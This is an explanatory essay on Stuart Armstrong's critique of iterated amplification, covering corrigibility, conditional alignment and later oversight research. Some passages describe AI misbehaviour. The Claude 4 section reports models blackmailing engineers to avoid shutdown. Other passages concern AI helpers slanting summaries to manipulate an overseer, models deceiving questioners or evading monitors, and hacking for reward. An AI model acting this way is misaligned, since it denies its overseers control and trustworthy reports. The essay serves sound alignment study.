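# Stuart Armstrong's critique of iterated amplification and distillation

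## How iterated amplification works and what Armstrong objected to

Iterated amplification, often called IDA for "iterated distillation and amplification", is a proposed method for training AI systems that are more capable than people and still act in people's interests. Paul Christiano set it out in a series of blog posts while working at the AI company OpenAI. In each cycle, a person works on a problem with the help of many copies of an AI system. A new system then learns to do, quickly and on its own, what the person and the copies did together. Copies of the new system become the person's helpers in the next cycle.

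On 27 March 2018 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment (getting AI systems to act in people's interests). He argued that iterated amplification and distillation depends on an idea of alignment that breaks down as the systems gain power. One reader, who had been working for some months with a non-profit that studied the method, called the post "basically the first serious critique I've seen so far".

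Armstrong worked mainly from *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The summary was new when he read it; habryka (2018) had recommended it to LessWrong readers on 5 March in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*.

### The problem and the scheme

Cotra starts from a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants an AI to be a good personal assistant, and the AI could in principle learn to do the job better than any human. The developer could reward the AI according to how satisfied people are with the eventual results, and let it find whatever behaviour earns the most reward. This training can discover strategies that no human would have thought of. But nobody knows how to write down an objective that covers everything people care about, so the AI optimises an approximation, and maximising even a nearly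 correct approximation could be disastrous.

The developer could instead train the AI to copy, step by step, what an expert assistant would do. This is much safer, though not perfectly safe, because the AI stays within the range of known human behaviour. For the same reason, it will never be much better than a human. Cotra asks how to get from such imitators to a system that is "both aligned and ultimately much more capable than the best humans".

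Christiano's answer is to have a human delegate work to many copies of an AI system. In Cotra's example, a human, H, trains a first system, A[0], by imitation or some similarly narrow technique. A[0] can do what H can do in the job, such as understand instructions, write emails and schedule meetings. It has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can use many copies at once. So H asks one copy to find the best time for a client's recurring team meetings, another to choose the client's lunch and another to balance the client's budget, and then combines the answers.

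Cotra writes Amplify(H, A[0]) for the whole group: H, the copies and any other tools. The group is slow and expensive next to a single copy of A[0], but its decisions are much better. The next step is distillation. Developers train a new system, A[1], to reproduce quickly what the group does. H then works with copies of A[1], and the group they form becomes the model for A[2]. In general:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

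H takes part in every round and remains an ordinary human throughout. Only the helpers improve.

A commenter under Cotra's summary calculated how quickly this could add up. Suppose A[0] is a rock, which provides no help, and H uses two copies of the current system in each round. A[1] imitates H working alone, which is one person's work. A[2] imitates H plus two copies of A[1], or three people's work. A[3] imitates seven people and A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1, so A[20] imitates more than a million. The calculation assumes that distillation is perfect and that a million people can solve a problem by each handling a small piece of it. The second assumption is far from obvious.

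The rock also matters because the early systems may be much weaker than H. Cotra's near-human A[0] makes the example easy to follow, but another commenter called it misleading and pointed to a discussion in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it. If the early systems are that weak, they can't have learned everything H values, so whatever makes them "aligned" at that stage has to be something simpler.

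### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano and Cotra both explain the method by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. For a given board position, the program's neural network produces a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of who will win, v. Before choosing a move, the program runs a 1,600-step search through possible continuations, using p and v to decide which ones to explore. This search, which corresponds to amplification, usually finds a stronger move than the one p rates highest. Training then adjusts p towards the moves the search selected, which corresponds to distillation. A better p makes the next search stronger, which gives p better moves to imitate, and the cycle repeats until further searching no longer improves on p.

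Christiano made the comparison in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, and got some details of the program wrong. The LessWrong user fig pointed out in *fig's shortform* that his wording suggests a program that learns p and v first and searches afterwards. AlphaGo Zero starts from random play and searches throughout its training. Christiano also wrote that its search plays games out to the end to see who wins, which it does not. The corrections help the comparison, because Christiano needs the search to happen inside the training loop.

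Other differences between AlphaGo Zero and Christiano's scheme matter more. Amplification in AlphaGo Zero is a fixed algorithm, while in Christiano's scheme a person decides what to delegate and how to interpret the answers. Go also has a final score, a signal that a person working with a group of assistants doesn't have. As a commenter under Christiano's post observed, somebody wins a game of Go even when both players move at random, and this result grounds the training in actual outcomes.

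Christiano wrote that a search of this kind aimed at a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment", though he thought that letting a system "think longer" might. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that the loop can build great ability from almost nothing, but it is no evidence about whether the resulting system would be aligned with H, which is what Armstrong doubted.

### Cotra's three conditions and a missing idea

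Cotra described the scheme as a template, with slots for an Amplify procedure and a Distil procedure that nobody yet knew how to build. She listed three conditions that seemed necessary for it to work, and added that they were probably not sufficient:

1. Distillation robustly preserves alignment. Given an aligned H, developers can train a much faster system that behaves as H would have behaved, without introducing "misaligned optimization" or losing important parts of what H values.
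2. Amplification robustly preserves alignment. Given an aligned system A, there is some way to call on it many times within a larger process that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimisation.
3. At least some human experts can amplify themselves without limit. Above some threshold of general ability, a person with enough time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and some humans are above that threshold.

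The third condition is a very strong claim about human thought, and Cotra gave no argument for it. She noted that the non-profit Ought was gathering evidence on the second and third conditions. She also left open how much the training would cost.

Her summary does not mention corrigibility, which is central to how Christiano expected the scheme to stay safe. In *Corrigibility*, a post from June 2017, he called an AI corrigible if it helps its users find and fix mistakes in how they built it, keeps them informed about its behaviour and leaves them in effective control. Armstrong later summarised this as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". A weak early system could plausibly be corrigible without knowing much about what H values, and Christiano hoped that each system would pass corrigibility on to the next.

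Armstrong did not discuss corrigibility in March either. Two weeks later, in *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), he credited the computer engineer Wei Dai with pointing out the gap. The original critique therefore addresses Cotra's version of the scheme, and some of it may not apply to Christiano's. How much applies depends on whether corrigibility is easier to define and preserve than alignment, which Armstrong later disputed.

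### A prize for bad news

Armstrong wrote the critique in response to *Prize for probable problems*, an early 2018 post in which Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Entrants had until 20 April to post a link in the comments, and could submit work they had already published. Christiano would choose one to three favourites, but did not promise that his choices would be defensible.

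He already knew of many possible problems and listed several that he thought might be fatal. Some important parts of human thinking might be too big for an AI to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to break into safe pieces. Amplification might magnify certain errors in ways that are hard to control. Corrigibility might be incoherent or too hard to learn, or amplification might fail to preserve it. Even a well-amplified overseer might be unable to tell when the system in training was doing something catastrophic.

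Christiano was most excited about criticism that "plays both sides", in which an entrant would not only raise a problem but also work through the plausible responses and show that the natural fixes keep failing.

Armstrong's post only partly fits that description. He gave two examples of how a manipulative agent might arise inside the scheme, but wrote that they "could be easily patched". He thought he could probably come up with more, and that people could very likely patch those too. He worried that nobody would know when they had found the last one, and he called patching until no more holes turn up "a disastrous way of doing things". Christiano was asking for reasons to think the scheme must fail, while Armstrong wanted a principled reason to think it would not, and said that none existed. Both could be right, since Christiano did not claim to have a solution.

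Christiano split the money three ways and gave none of it to Armstrong. Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces and for the discussion around it. William Saunders received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint, which Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, summarised as a choice about how much text the human overseer may see at once.

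The remaining $3,000 went to a user named eric_langlois for an argument about "security amplification", the hope that a group can be harder to manipulate than its individual members. One proposed method is to show each member only a small piece of any input, too small to carry an attack. Langlois replied that simple parts very easily combine into a system that can run any program. An attacker could then write an input that acts as a program for the whole group, even if no member sees anything harmful. Armstrong has a similar theme, that safe behaviour by each part does not guarantee safe behaviour by the whole, but Langlois tied it to one mechanism in Christiano's plans.

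### The four criticisms

Armstrong summarised his case in four points:

1. "Preserve alignment" is not a valid concept, and descriptions of the method use the word "alignment" badly.
2. The method works only if people also solve many other problems, as with any approach to alignment. His examples include stopping the AI helpers from manipulating H and turning H's half-formed preferences into a single goal.
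3. The process may produce powerful agents inside the system that try to manipulate it.
4. If people do solve the problems in the second point, it isn't clear that much of the method remains.

The first two objections were the core of Armstrong's critique, and the third was "a strong extra worry". He was considerably less convinced of the fourth and called it the weakest part of his case.

Later in the post he was also fairly optimistic that Christiano or someone else would find a principled way to deal with internal agents. He was far more worried about working out what humans want. The fourth point is based on that problem too. Anyone who could fully specify human values could use them to directly program a friendly AI (a hypothetical system that acts in human interests in almost all circumstances and at all levels of power) and would not need rounds of amplification.

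Armstrong's first point is the most unusual of the four because it concerns something that Cotra's conditions take for granted. Cotra stated that amplification must preserve alignment, and wrote cautiously that "we can hope" the group of copies of A[0] is aligned too, since each copy goes on acting as a human assistant would. Armstrong objected that this condition has no clear meaning as it stands, because it treats alignment as a property that a system has whatever its tasks and however much power it holds.

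Armstrong thinks nearly all alignment is conditional. A spam filter is aligned with people as long as it cannot influence which messages they send or receive. If it gained that influence, it might no longer be aligned, even though the filter itself had not changed. Human alignment is conditional too, since people can be made to act against their own interests in many circumstances. Only the hypothetical friendly AI would be aligned more or less unconditionally. Iterated amplification changes the circumstances by design, because each new system is supposed to do more than the one before.

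Armstrong found assumptions that Cotra's list leaves out. One is that a helper can do its small task safely without knowing what the larger task is for. Another is that H still makes the decisions in later rounds, when H knows about the problem only from summaries and predictions that the helpers wrote.

Armstrong had "no real objections" to distillation, apart from the possibility that it adds small amounts of noise and error, and he regarded its success as more an empirical question than a theoretical one. His case therefore rests mainly on amplification and on the growth in power from one round to the next. He may have conceded too much, because in his third criticism distillation is the step that turns H's habit of accepting the first answer that looks good into a system skilled at producing answers H will accept. A commenter under Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, by contrast, thought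 that making distillation safe was probably the hardest part of the whole approach.

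## Whether alignment carries over from one system to the next

Armstrong's first criticism concerns two things that grow from round to round. He writes T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among, which stand in for its power. Let Aligned(A, T, P) mean that system A acts in people's interests when it works on the tasks T using the policies P. "Preserving alignment" could then mean:

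Aligned(A[n], T[n], P[n]) ⇒ Aligned(A[n+1], T[n], P[n])

Armstrong agreed that people could probably define a process with this property. It makes the new system safe at the old system's job. But each new system is supposed to do more, so the scheme needs a different property:

Aligned(A[n], T[n], P[n]) ⇒ Aligned(A[n+1], T[n+1], P[n+1])

The first property does not imply the second, and it can't even be applied repeatedly to get from one system to the next. Getting from A[1] to A[2] requires A[1] to be aligned on its own tasks, T[1], but the previous round showed only that A[1] was aligned on T[0]. If the tasks and policies stay fixed, the property can be applied repeatedly, but it then gives people reason to trust the enormously capable A[20] only on T[0] tasks, such as scheduling meetings.

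Besides the spam filter, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of a box-moving agent that is safe as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead. At 17 moves, it could become dangerous with the same goal, because it may find a plan that always suited that goal but that it could not find before. No test of the 16-move version would have revealed that plan.

A LessWrong commenter later gave the example of an AI that nobody has aligned with respect to its energy use. It starts at 1 watt and uses ten times more after each round of improvement. This hardly matters until the tenth round, when it draws 10 gigawatts, which is clearly a problem. Nine rounds later it draws 10 billion gigawatts, which is a catastrophe, though its attitude to energy hasn't changed. Anyone with a meter would notice this fault in time, so the worrying cases are those involving quantities that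 nobody thinks to measure.

### Small tasks without context

Armstrong doubted that a copy of A[n] could do a small task safely without knowing the plan that the task was part of. For example, whether an AI should kill a pigeon depends on whether the bird is the last male passenger pigeon or a common one in a city with too many pigeons and many famous statues. Innocent tasks raise the same difficulty, since an AI driving someone to an important meeting has to know whether it may run over a pigeon on the way.

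Armstrong saw two ways to give the copy what it needs. H could send it the full context, but then every copy would have to understand the whole problem, and dividing the work would achieve nothing. Or H could fully specify the task, including every tradeoff the copy might meet. For anything complicated, Armstrong considered this as hard as building a friendly AI.

A middle option is to give a copy part of the context and let it ask when something looks odd, as a human employee would. This works as long as the copy can recognise what is odd, but a copy that has never heard of passenger pigeons won't stop to ask about one. Wei Dai's prize-winning post was about this kind of background knowledge.

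Dai compared helpfulness to translation. Good translators know much more than they can put into words, and that knowledge is lost if a sentence is split among people who each see only a fragment. Working out what a user means may be similar, because it draws on a model of the user, a general sense of what people are like and a feel for weighing considerations. Dai argued that a system built from small pieces would be too literal and would misread ambiguous requests without noticing. But larger pieces could contain inputs that corrupt whoever reads them. Learning from outside experts doesn't avoid this dilemma, since the system would also have to consult them in small or large pieces.

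Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, showed how small the pieces of a task might have to be. A "high-bandwidth" overseer can spend between 15 minutes and a day on any input. But if a misleading argument or a threat corrupts one copy of this overseer, that copy can pass the attack on to others. A "low-bandwidth" overseer sees only inputs from a finite set, which people can try to check for attacks beforehand. Christiano had guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would probably not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller set covers phrases of two words and the larger covers phrases of about seven. Saunders pointed out that a lookup table of responses could then replace the human. Any doubt that a vast arrangement of lookup tables could do some task therefore also applies to the low-bandwidth scheme.

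Christiano thought such a system could recover much of the lost ability. He described a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears, then defends that claim by describing the lines that form the ears, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single pixel and the judge looks at it. He had played three rounds and believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He also believed amplification could classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

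Saunders also gave an example in which small tasks go wrong without any attack. The system splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into two questions, one about what the user values and one about which action is best according to those values. Each looks harmless, but together they yield an action that optimises an approximate model of the user, which is the danger Cotra started from. In discussion with Dai, Christiano agreed that the second question was bad. He suggested asking instead what the system should do given its best guess about the user's values, so that it keeps treating those values as a guess. This puts some context back into the subtask, as Armstrong would have predicted, but it adds only a few words, not the whole plan.

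Dai later said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano still called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

### Alignment by induction

In September 2018, after a discussion with Christiano, Armstrong returned to the question of what the scheme is supposed to preserve. He described a chain of inspection in which H checks A[0], A[0] checks A[1], and so on. Armstrong questioned the intuition that a nice system could check whether its successor is nice too. He argued that A[n] may be nice only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain policies, and that this kind of niceness does not pass to the next system.

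Christiano told him that "alignment" here meant something stronger. An aligned system takes no unaligned actions, and it also judges the decisions of a more powerful system in a way that keeps that system aligned, in this same strong sense. Call the property C:

C(A[n]) holds if A[n] acts well and judges A[n+1] in a way that ensures C(A[n+1])

If C holds for A[0], it holds for every later system. Armstrong conceded that this concept "does induct properly", but found it far less intuitive. His reservation was reasonable. The induction now follows directly from the definition, but H has to establish that A[0] has a property which includes a claim about how systems many rounds later will judge their own successors. One commenter joked that H is really A[−1] and H's parents are A[−2], so the induction has no valid start. The point is fair, given Armstrong's view that humans are themselves only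 conditionally aligned.

Armstrong expected one of four outcomes for any version of C that people might apply to H and A[0]:

1. C does not carry over from one system to the next.
2. C already contains the whole of a friendly AI's utility function (a complete ranking of outcomes by how good they are for people). The induction works but adds nothing.
3. C carries over but is too narrow to define a good candidate for such a function.
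4. C carries over and the result is friendly, but only one or two steps of the induction were necessary.

He thought the first three were more likely. The fourth resembles a use he had allowed for in March, in which a group such as Amplify(H, A[10]) works out how to extract human preferences and people then program a friendly AI directly.

Another commenter accepted this forecast for systems that each maximise a simple utility function, but pointed out that the early systems need not do so. A system might want to help people, recognise that it doesn't know how best to do so, and therefore ask for feedback and defer to them. It could stay in that state for many rounds before it learned enough about human values to act on them directly, in which case the induction would have mattered. The commenter claimed only that this was plausible, but it is still a gap in Armstrong's list, which measures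 C by how much of a friendly utility function it contains. The commenter's argument assumes that systems will continue to defer as they become more powerful, which Armstrong had already disputed in his post on corrigibility.

Another, more practical objection was that A[n] might not be capable enough to assess A[n+1]. Smaller steps would make each assessment easier, but the chain would need more of them, and each could fail.

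### Trying to help and knowing how

Christiano's broader use of the word "alignment" helps explain why he thought something like C was possible. In his sense, often called intent alignment, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it makes mistakes.

By this standard the spam filter was never aligned, because it isn't trying to help anybody. It behaves well because it can do little else, so if it misbehaves when given more influence, it hasn't lost any alignment. An assistant that is trying to help could keep trying when its tasks and powers change. So "preserve alignment" has a reasonable meaning, and Armstrong went too far in saying it isn't a valid concept.

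Christiano himself told Dai that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that there is "no automatic reason" for alignment to survive amplification. He hoped to find an inductive argument that it would survive.

Intent alignment also turns many of Armstrong's worries into worries about competence. Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money, and the AI hacking into his bank undetectably because it did not know that this was against his morals. Christiano called this a competence failure that a system could probably learn to avoid. It would be a failure of intent if the AI had hidden the hack to escape correction. Dai then raised the case of an AI that mistreats simulated minds because it has failed to learn that its user objects. Christiano allowed that even this AI could be aligned, and classed such moral errors under AI safety more broadly. Dai replied that past some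 level of error it no longer makes sense to say that an AI is "trying" to do what the user wants, but he didn't know where that level was, and Christiano had no formal definition to offer.

According to Saunders's summary, Christiano claimed only that the agent would be about as capable as some known unaligned machine learning method. He did not promise that it would never take a catastrophic action, that it would never misunderstand its user's values, or that it could design its own successors safely.

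An AI that means well is therefore intent-aligned even if it runs over the last passenger pigeon. The distinction matters because the people in charge can correct a well-meaning system more easily than a hostile one. But they have difficulty telling which kind they have, because on the tasks T[n] with the policies P[n], a system that wants to help may behave exactly like one that lacks the means to do harm.

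### How far alignment training reaches

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for earlier models that people used mostly for chat. But in fictional tests that gave the Claude 4 models tools and an ethical dilemma, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed this mainly to gaps in the safety training rather than to training that had rewarded the behaviour. In Armstrong's terms, the models had gained new policies to which their alignment had not extended.

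Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The obvious one was to train it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with more of this data, 85 million tokens (word fragments) in all.

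A very different dataset, made of chats in which the user faced a dilemma and Claude only gave advice, did equally well with just 3 million tokens. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on close copies of the test had improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

These results count against the strongest reading of Armstrong's criticism, because the AI's good behaviour when giving advice carried over to situations where it had to act. They also show that a good score near the training data is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The experiments changed the model's tasks and tools but left its general ability much the same, so they don't show what happens when the learner also becomes more capable.

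Good behaviour in training may not show which values a model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave, before giving them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents had described.

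The evidence on training with documents is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They found that such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, documents about aligned and misaligned AIs led to similar scores. Developers evidently can't yet predict how far a given kind of alignment training will reach.

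Armstrong gave his general view in the title of an April 2021 post, *If you don't design for extrapolation, you'll extrapolate poorly—possibly fatally*. Christiano now works on a closely related problem, how to explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict when it will fail in new circumstances, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) writes that people have "only very crude tools to control how models generalize". He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI. He also thinks that a model that would try to take over the US government need not differ in any conceptually surprising way from one that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to earn reward. It would just be smarter. This is very close to Armstrong's point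 about conditional alignment.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Property C also requires each system to judge a more capable one. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such oversight methods in production.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled a chain much like Armstrong's, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They treated oversight as a contest between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability:

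1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

In their debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a third model picked the winner. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, generally stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good judge might still judge well when faced with very persuasive systems.

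The forecast for the whole chain is much less encouraging. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, given a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini and the best number of steps in between. A judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50% of the time. The estimated success rates for their other three games were 9.4% to 13.5%, though random play almost never wins those.

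The estimate is an extrapolation, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points. It also assumes that a model that has passed inspection is fit to serve as the next Guard, which is what Armstrong questioned.

Later experiments help show when a weak judge can evaluate a stronger model's answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with it. Compared with the proposer alone, adding the critic improved the weaker judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the problems alone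 and the stronger model 62.5%, so a critic can help even when the gap in ability is large. But these problems had definite answers, and the critics were not trying to deceive anyone.

The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which the stronger models settle their differences step by step instead of debating. With one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger judges. A chain of increasingly capable judges might therefore need to switch methods as the judges become more capable.

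These experiments all test whether a judge can recognise a right answer or catch an opponent. Property C also requires A[n] to ensure that A[n+1] will be a good judge of A[n+2], which none of the experiments tests.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the study was designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate did not help them. Results for the AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

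Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges deliberate. When the judges were alike, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the judges were diverse, but the helpers in iterated amplification are copies of a single system.

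## Whether the human can stay in charge

In those experiments, judges could at least see the answers they were judging. After many rounds of iterated amplification, H may have to decide questions that nobody can understand without help, using material that the helpers wrote.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compares H to a king with all-seeing ministers. Suppose that after a large number N of rounds, H and many copies of A[N] are working on an immensely important problem, such as ending death. H asks some copies to summarise the facts and others to predict what each policy would do, then decides. Armstrong argued that the copies could push H towards any decision by how they phrased their summaries.

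If the copies coordinated their lies, H could do nothing about it. But Armstrong thought a much more severe problem would arise if the copies merely shared a bias and could influence H, even if they never lied or colluded. Suppose every copy describes a policy's economic effects in detail and gives its effects on friendship one line at the end. Even if every sentence is true, H will tend to pick policies that are good for the economy. Asking another copy won't help, because the copies all have the same bias, whereas real ministers disagree with each other.

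The obvious remedy is to require accurate and informative summaries, but Armstrong denied that this is a clear category. He thought human preferences made it especially hard to define:

- They are contradictory, so H has to settle conflicts between values along the way, and will do so more or less at random. A religious fanatic might decide to stop valuing doubt. Someone else might simply not think of a value at the moment when it matters.
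- They are underdefined. If H endorses love and friendship without saying in enough detail what they are, the result may be a world with some empty ritual in their place.
- They are manipulable. Perhaps every way of summarising the facts changes what H wants, in which case no summary is neutral.

H could aim lower and ask only for a useful piece of infrastructure, but would then have to ask the same copies whether the project had harmful side effects.

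Armstrong listed six problems and said that the scheme needs major solutions to most of them:

1. Stopping superintelligent agents from coordinating with each other.
2. Stopping them from deliberately manipulating H.
3. Defining what it means to share information with H informatively.
4. Turning H's half-formed preferences into a single reward.
5. Keeping that reward stable when the AI's basic picture of the world changes.
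6. Defining "low impact", so that H can ask for projects with few side effects.

Armstrong didn't see how a framework that doesn't address these problems would solve them as a side effect. Better training might remove collusion and deliberate manipulation, which are faults in the helpers. But H's half-formed preferences would remain a problem even if every helper were perfectly honest.

### Learning to be helpful instead of learning values

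Dai replied that each A[n] is meant to learn corrigibility from H, not a full set of human values, so nobody would have to turn H's preferences into a single reward first.

Dai's main reason for hope was that an AI's corrigibility may tolerate more error than its values. An AI with slightly wrong values might manipulate H into accepting them, or prevent people from turning it off. Intuitively, its corrigibility would have to be much further off for it to do either. Dai added that this "may well be a mirage". The hope also depends on H trying to help the user rather than promote H's own values, so a fanatic in that role would ruin the scheme.

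Christiano had argued in *Corrigibility* that an AI doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they dislike being lied to, or that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button. These predictions should improve as the AI gets smarter. An AI that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly can also tell that the overseer would like it to know them better. Christiano therefore expected a "broad basin of attraction", in which a sufficiently corrigible system tends to become more corrigible and to build corrigible successors. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small misstep does little harm. He thought this would also protect amplification against gradual value drift, unless the drift was large enough to destroy corrigibility.

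His examples are easy cases, though, since almost anyone would object to a lie or a disabled off switch. It is harder to predict whether H would object to a slanted summary, because H may not know what an unslanted one would look like.

### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong's answer, *The limits of corrigibility*, centres on cases of this harder kind. In one, an ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to see them all, so the valet could change the will just by putting flattering photos of one grandnephew on top. A corrigible valet would instead bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose relevant photos.

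Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? What if only very manipulative techniques would get him to admit it? Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, but has a badly mistaken idea of what he was like then. The valet is supposed to keep him in control, but that could mean following the man as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he imagines he was.

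In Armstrong's other case, the billionaire wants to give the money to charity. He has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, tell moving stories, or steer him towards health, animals or economic development. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's current values, and each would leave him with different values.

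Armstrong concluded that no list of forbidden methods can define corrigibility. An AI can learn not to threaten or trick people, but this achieves little if it can convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Corrigibility would have to be defined by outcomes, which means comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some ideal version of those beliefs and values. To make that comparison, the AI must work out most of what people truly value. It might need only a range of acceptable outcomes, but Armstrong asked why, even then, it should not pursue those values directly.

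Armstrong rejected only the strong, long-term form of corrigibility. Weaker forms could serve as "training wheels" while people use AI advisers to work out an adequate account of human values. For instance, designers could make an AI indifferent to certain kinds of influence, or use adversarial agents to expose flaws in a proposed outcome. At best, he thought, such techniques would turn the AI's manipulation of people into a random walk instead of a push towards a goal.

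The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later pointed out to Armstrong that an AI might sometimes have no corrigible action available, and could then say so. Armstrong accepted that this met his objection, but he found it hard to see how a powerful AI that inevitably influences people could follow this rule and still do anything.

### Asking the AI what it is trying to do

In the comments under Armstrong's post, Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely, but he thought motives could define it. Suppose his AI is holding a pleasant conversation in order to make him value X. He can ask what it is trying to achieve. If it answers truthfully, he will tell it not to influence him in ways he doesn't currently endorse, and it will stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, and the AI has to tell more and more lies to stay consistent. A series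 of such tests should separate AIs that behave corrigibly from those working hard to deceive.

Armstrong called this better than any version of corrigibility he had seen, but replied that an AI can easily mislead people with true answers. The valet, if asked what it was trying to achieve, could say that it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. "That wouldn't even be a lie", Armstrong wrote. He also thought the test helped little in the charity case, where the AI has to determine the billionaire's preferences.

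Shah objected that Armstrong was judging corrigibility by its outcomes, when Christiano's version also concerns motives. Shah thought nearly everything the valet might do in the charity case is corrigible if it has no ulterior motive. The valet would be incorrigible if it steered the billionaire towards administrative costs because that made charities easier for it to evaluate, but not if it did so because he is frugal. Even then, it would ideally list the ways it could persuade him and ask which he endorses. Shah granted that people lack a good definition of an AI's motivation and a good test for it, but thought both problems looked tractable.

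This is a good answer to the claim that corrigibility amounts to knowing people's true values. It also means accepting that a perfectly corrigible AI might lead the same man to any of several different sets of values. That may be tolerable for one billionaire with one valet, but it is more worrying if copies of a single system advise everybody and all favor the same values.

Dai argued this point further with an example in which the AI has no bad motive. It openly offers to explain the arguments for and against X, because it believes Christiano probably should value X. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and in trying to be clear it happens to make the arguments very convincing. Christiano could question it at length, get only honest answers and still end up with the wrong values.

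Dai then asked whether the AI should serve the original user, with the values that user had at the start, or the current user. In the first case there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pulls a persuaded user back. In the second there may be one, but the AI can move it. Christiano chose the current user. He wrote that the goal was for the AI to change the user's values only in the way the user wants, so that people are no worse off than if they had reflected normally.

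Dai worried that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, and that even small errors about this could grow into a large drift. Christiano agreed that corrigibility leaves these questions open, but gave them significantly lower priority than alignment. He was more concerned that AI would give people access to destructive technologies, or to new kinds of AI that existing alignment techniques did not cover. He also found it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries had altered values, in ways nobody endorsed, more than AI would. Dai doubted the comparison because superintelligent AIs would probably mediate most or all contact between people.

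Christiano seems to have moved towards Dai since then. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that, apart from misalignment, the risk of the transition to AI that scared him most was people reflecting badly on what they want. He said a society that goes down a bad path ends up content with it, and there is nobody outside to call for another try. His default picture of failed alignment was also close to Armstrong's king. He described a very rich person who keeps giving subordinates instructions that never really lead to anything, and who can't find out why or whom to hold accountable.

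### Whether solving the problems would make the scheme redundant

Armstrong's fourth criticism, the one he was least sure of, was that people who had solved all these problems could program a friendly AI directly and would not need the scheme.

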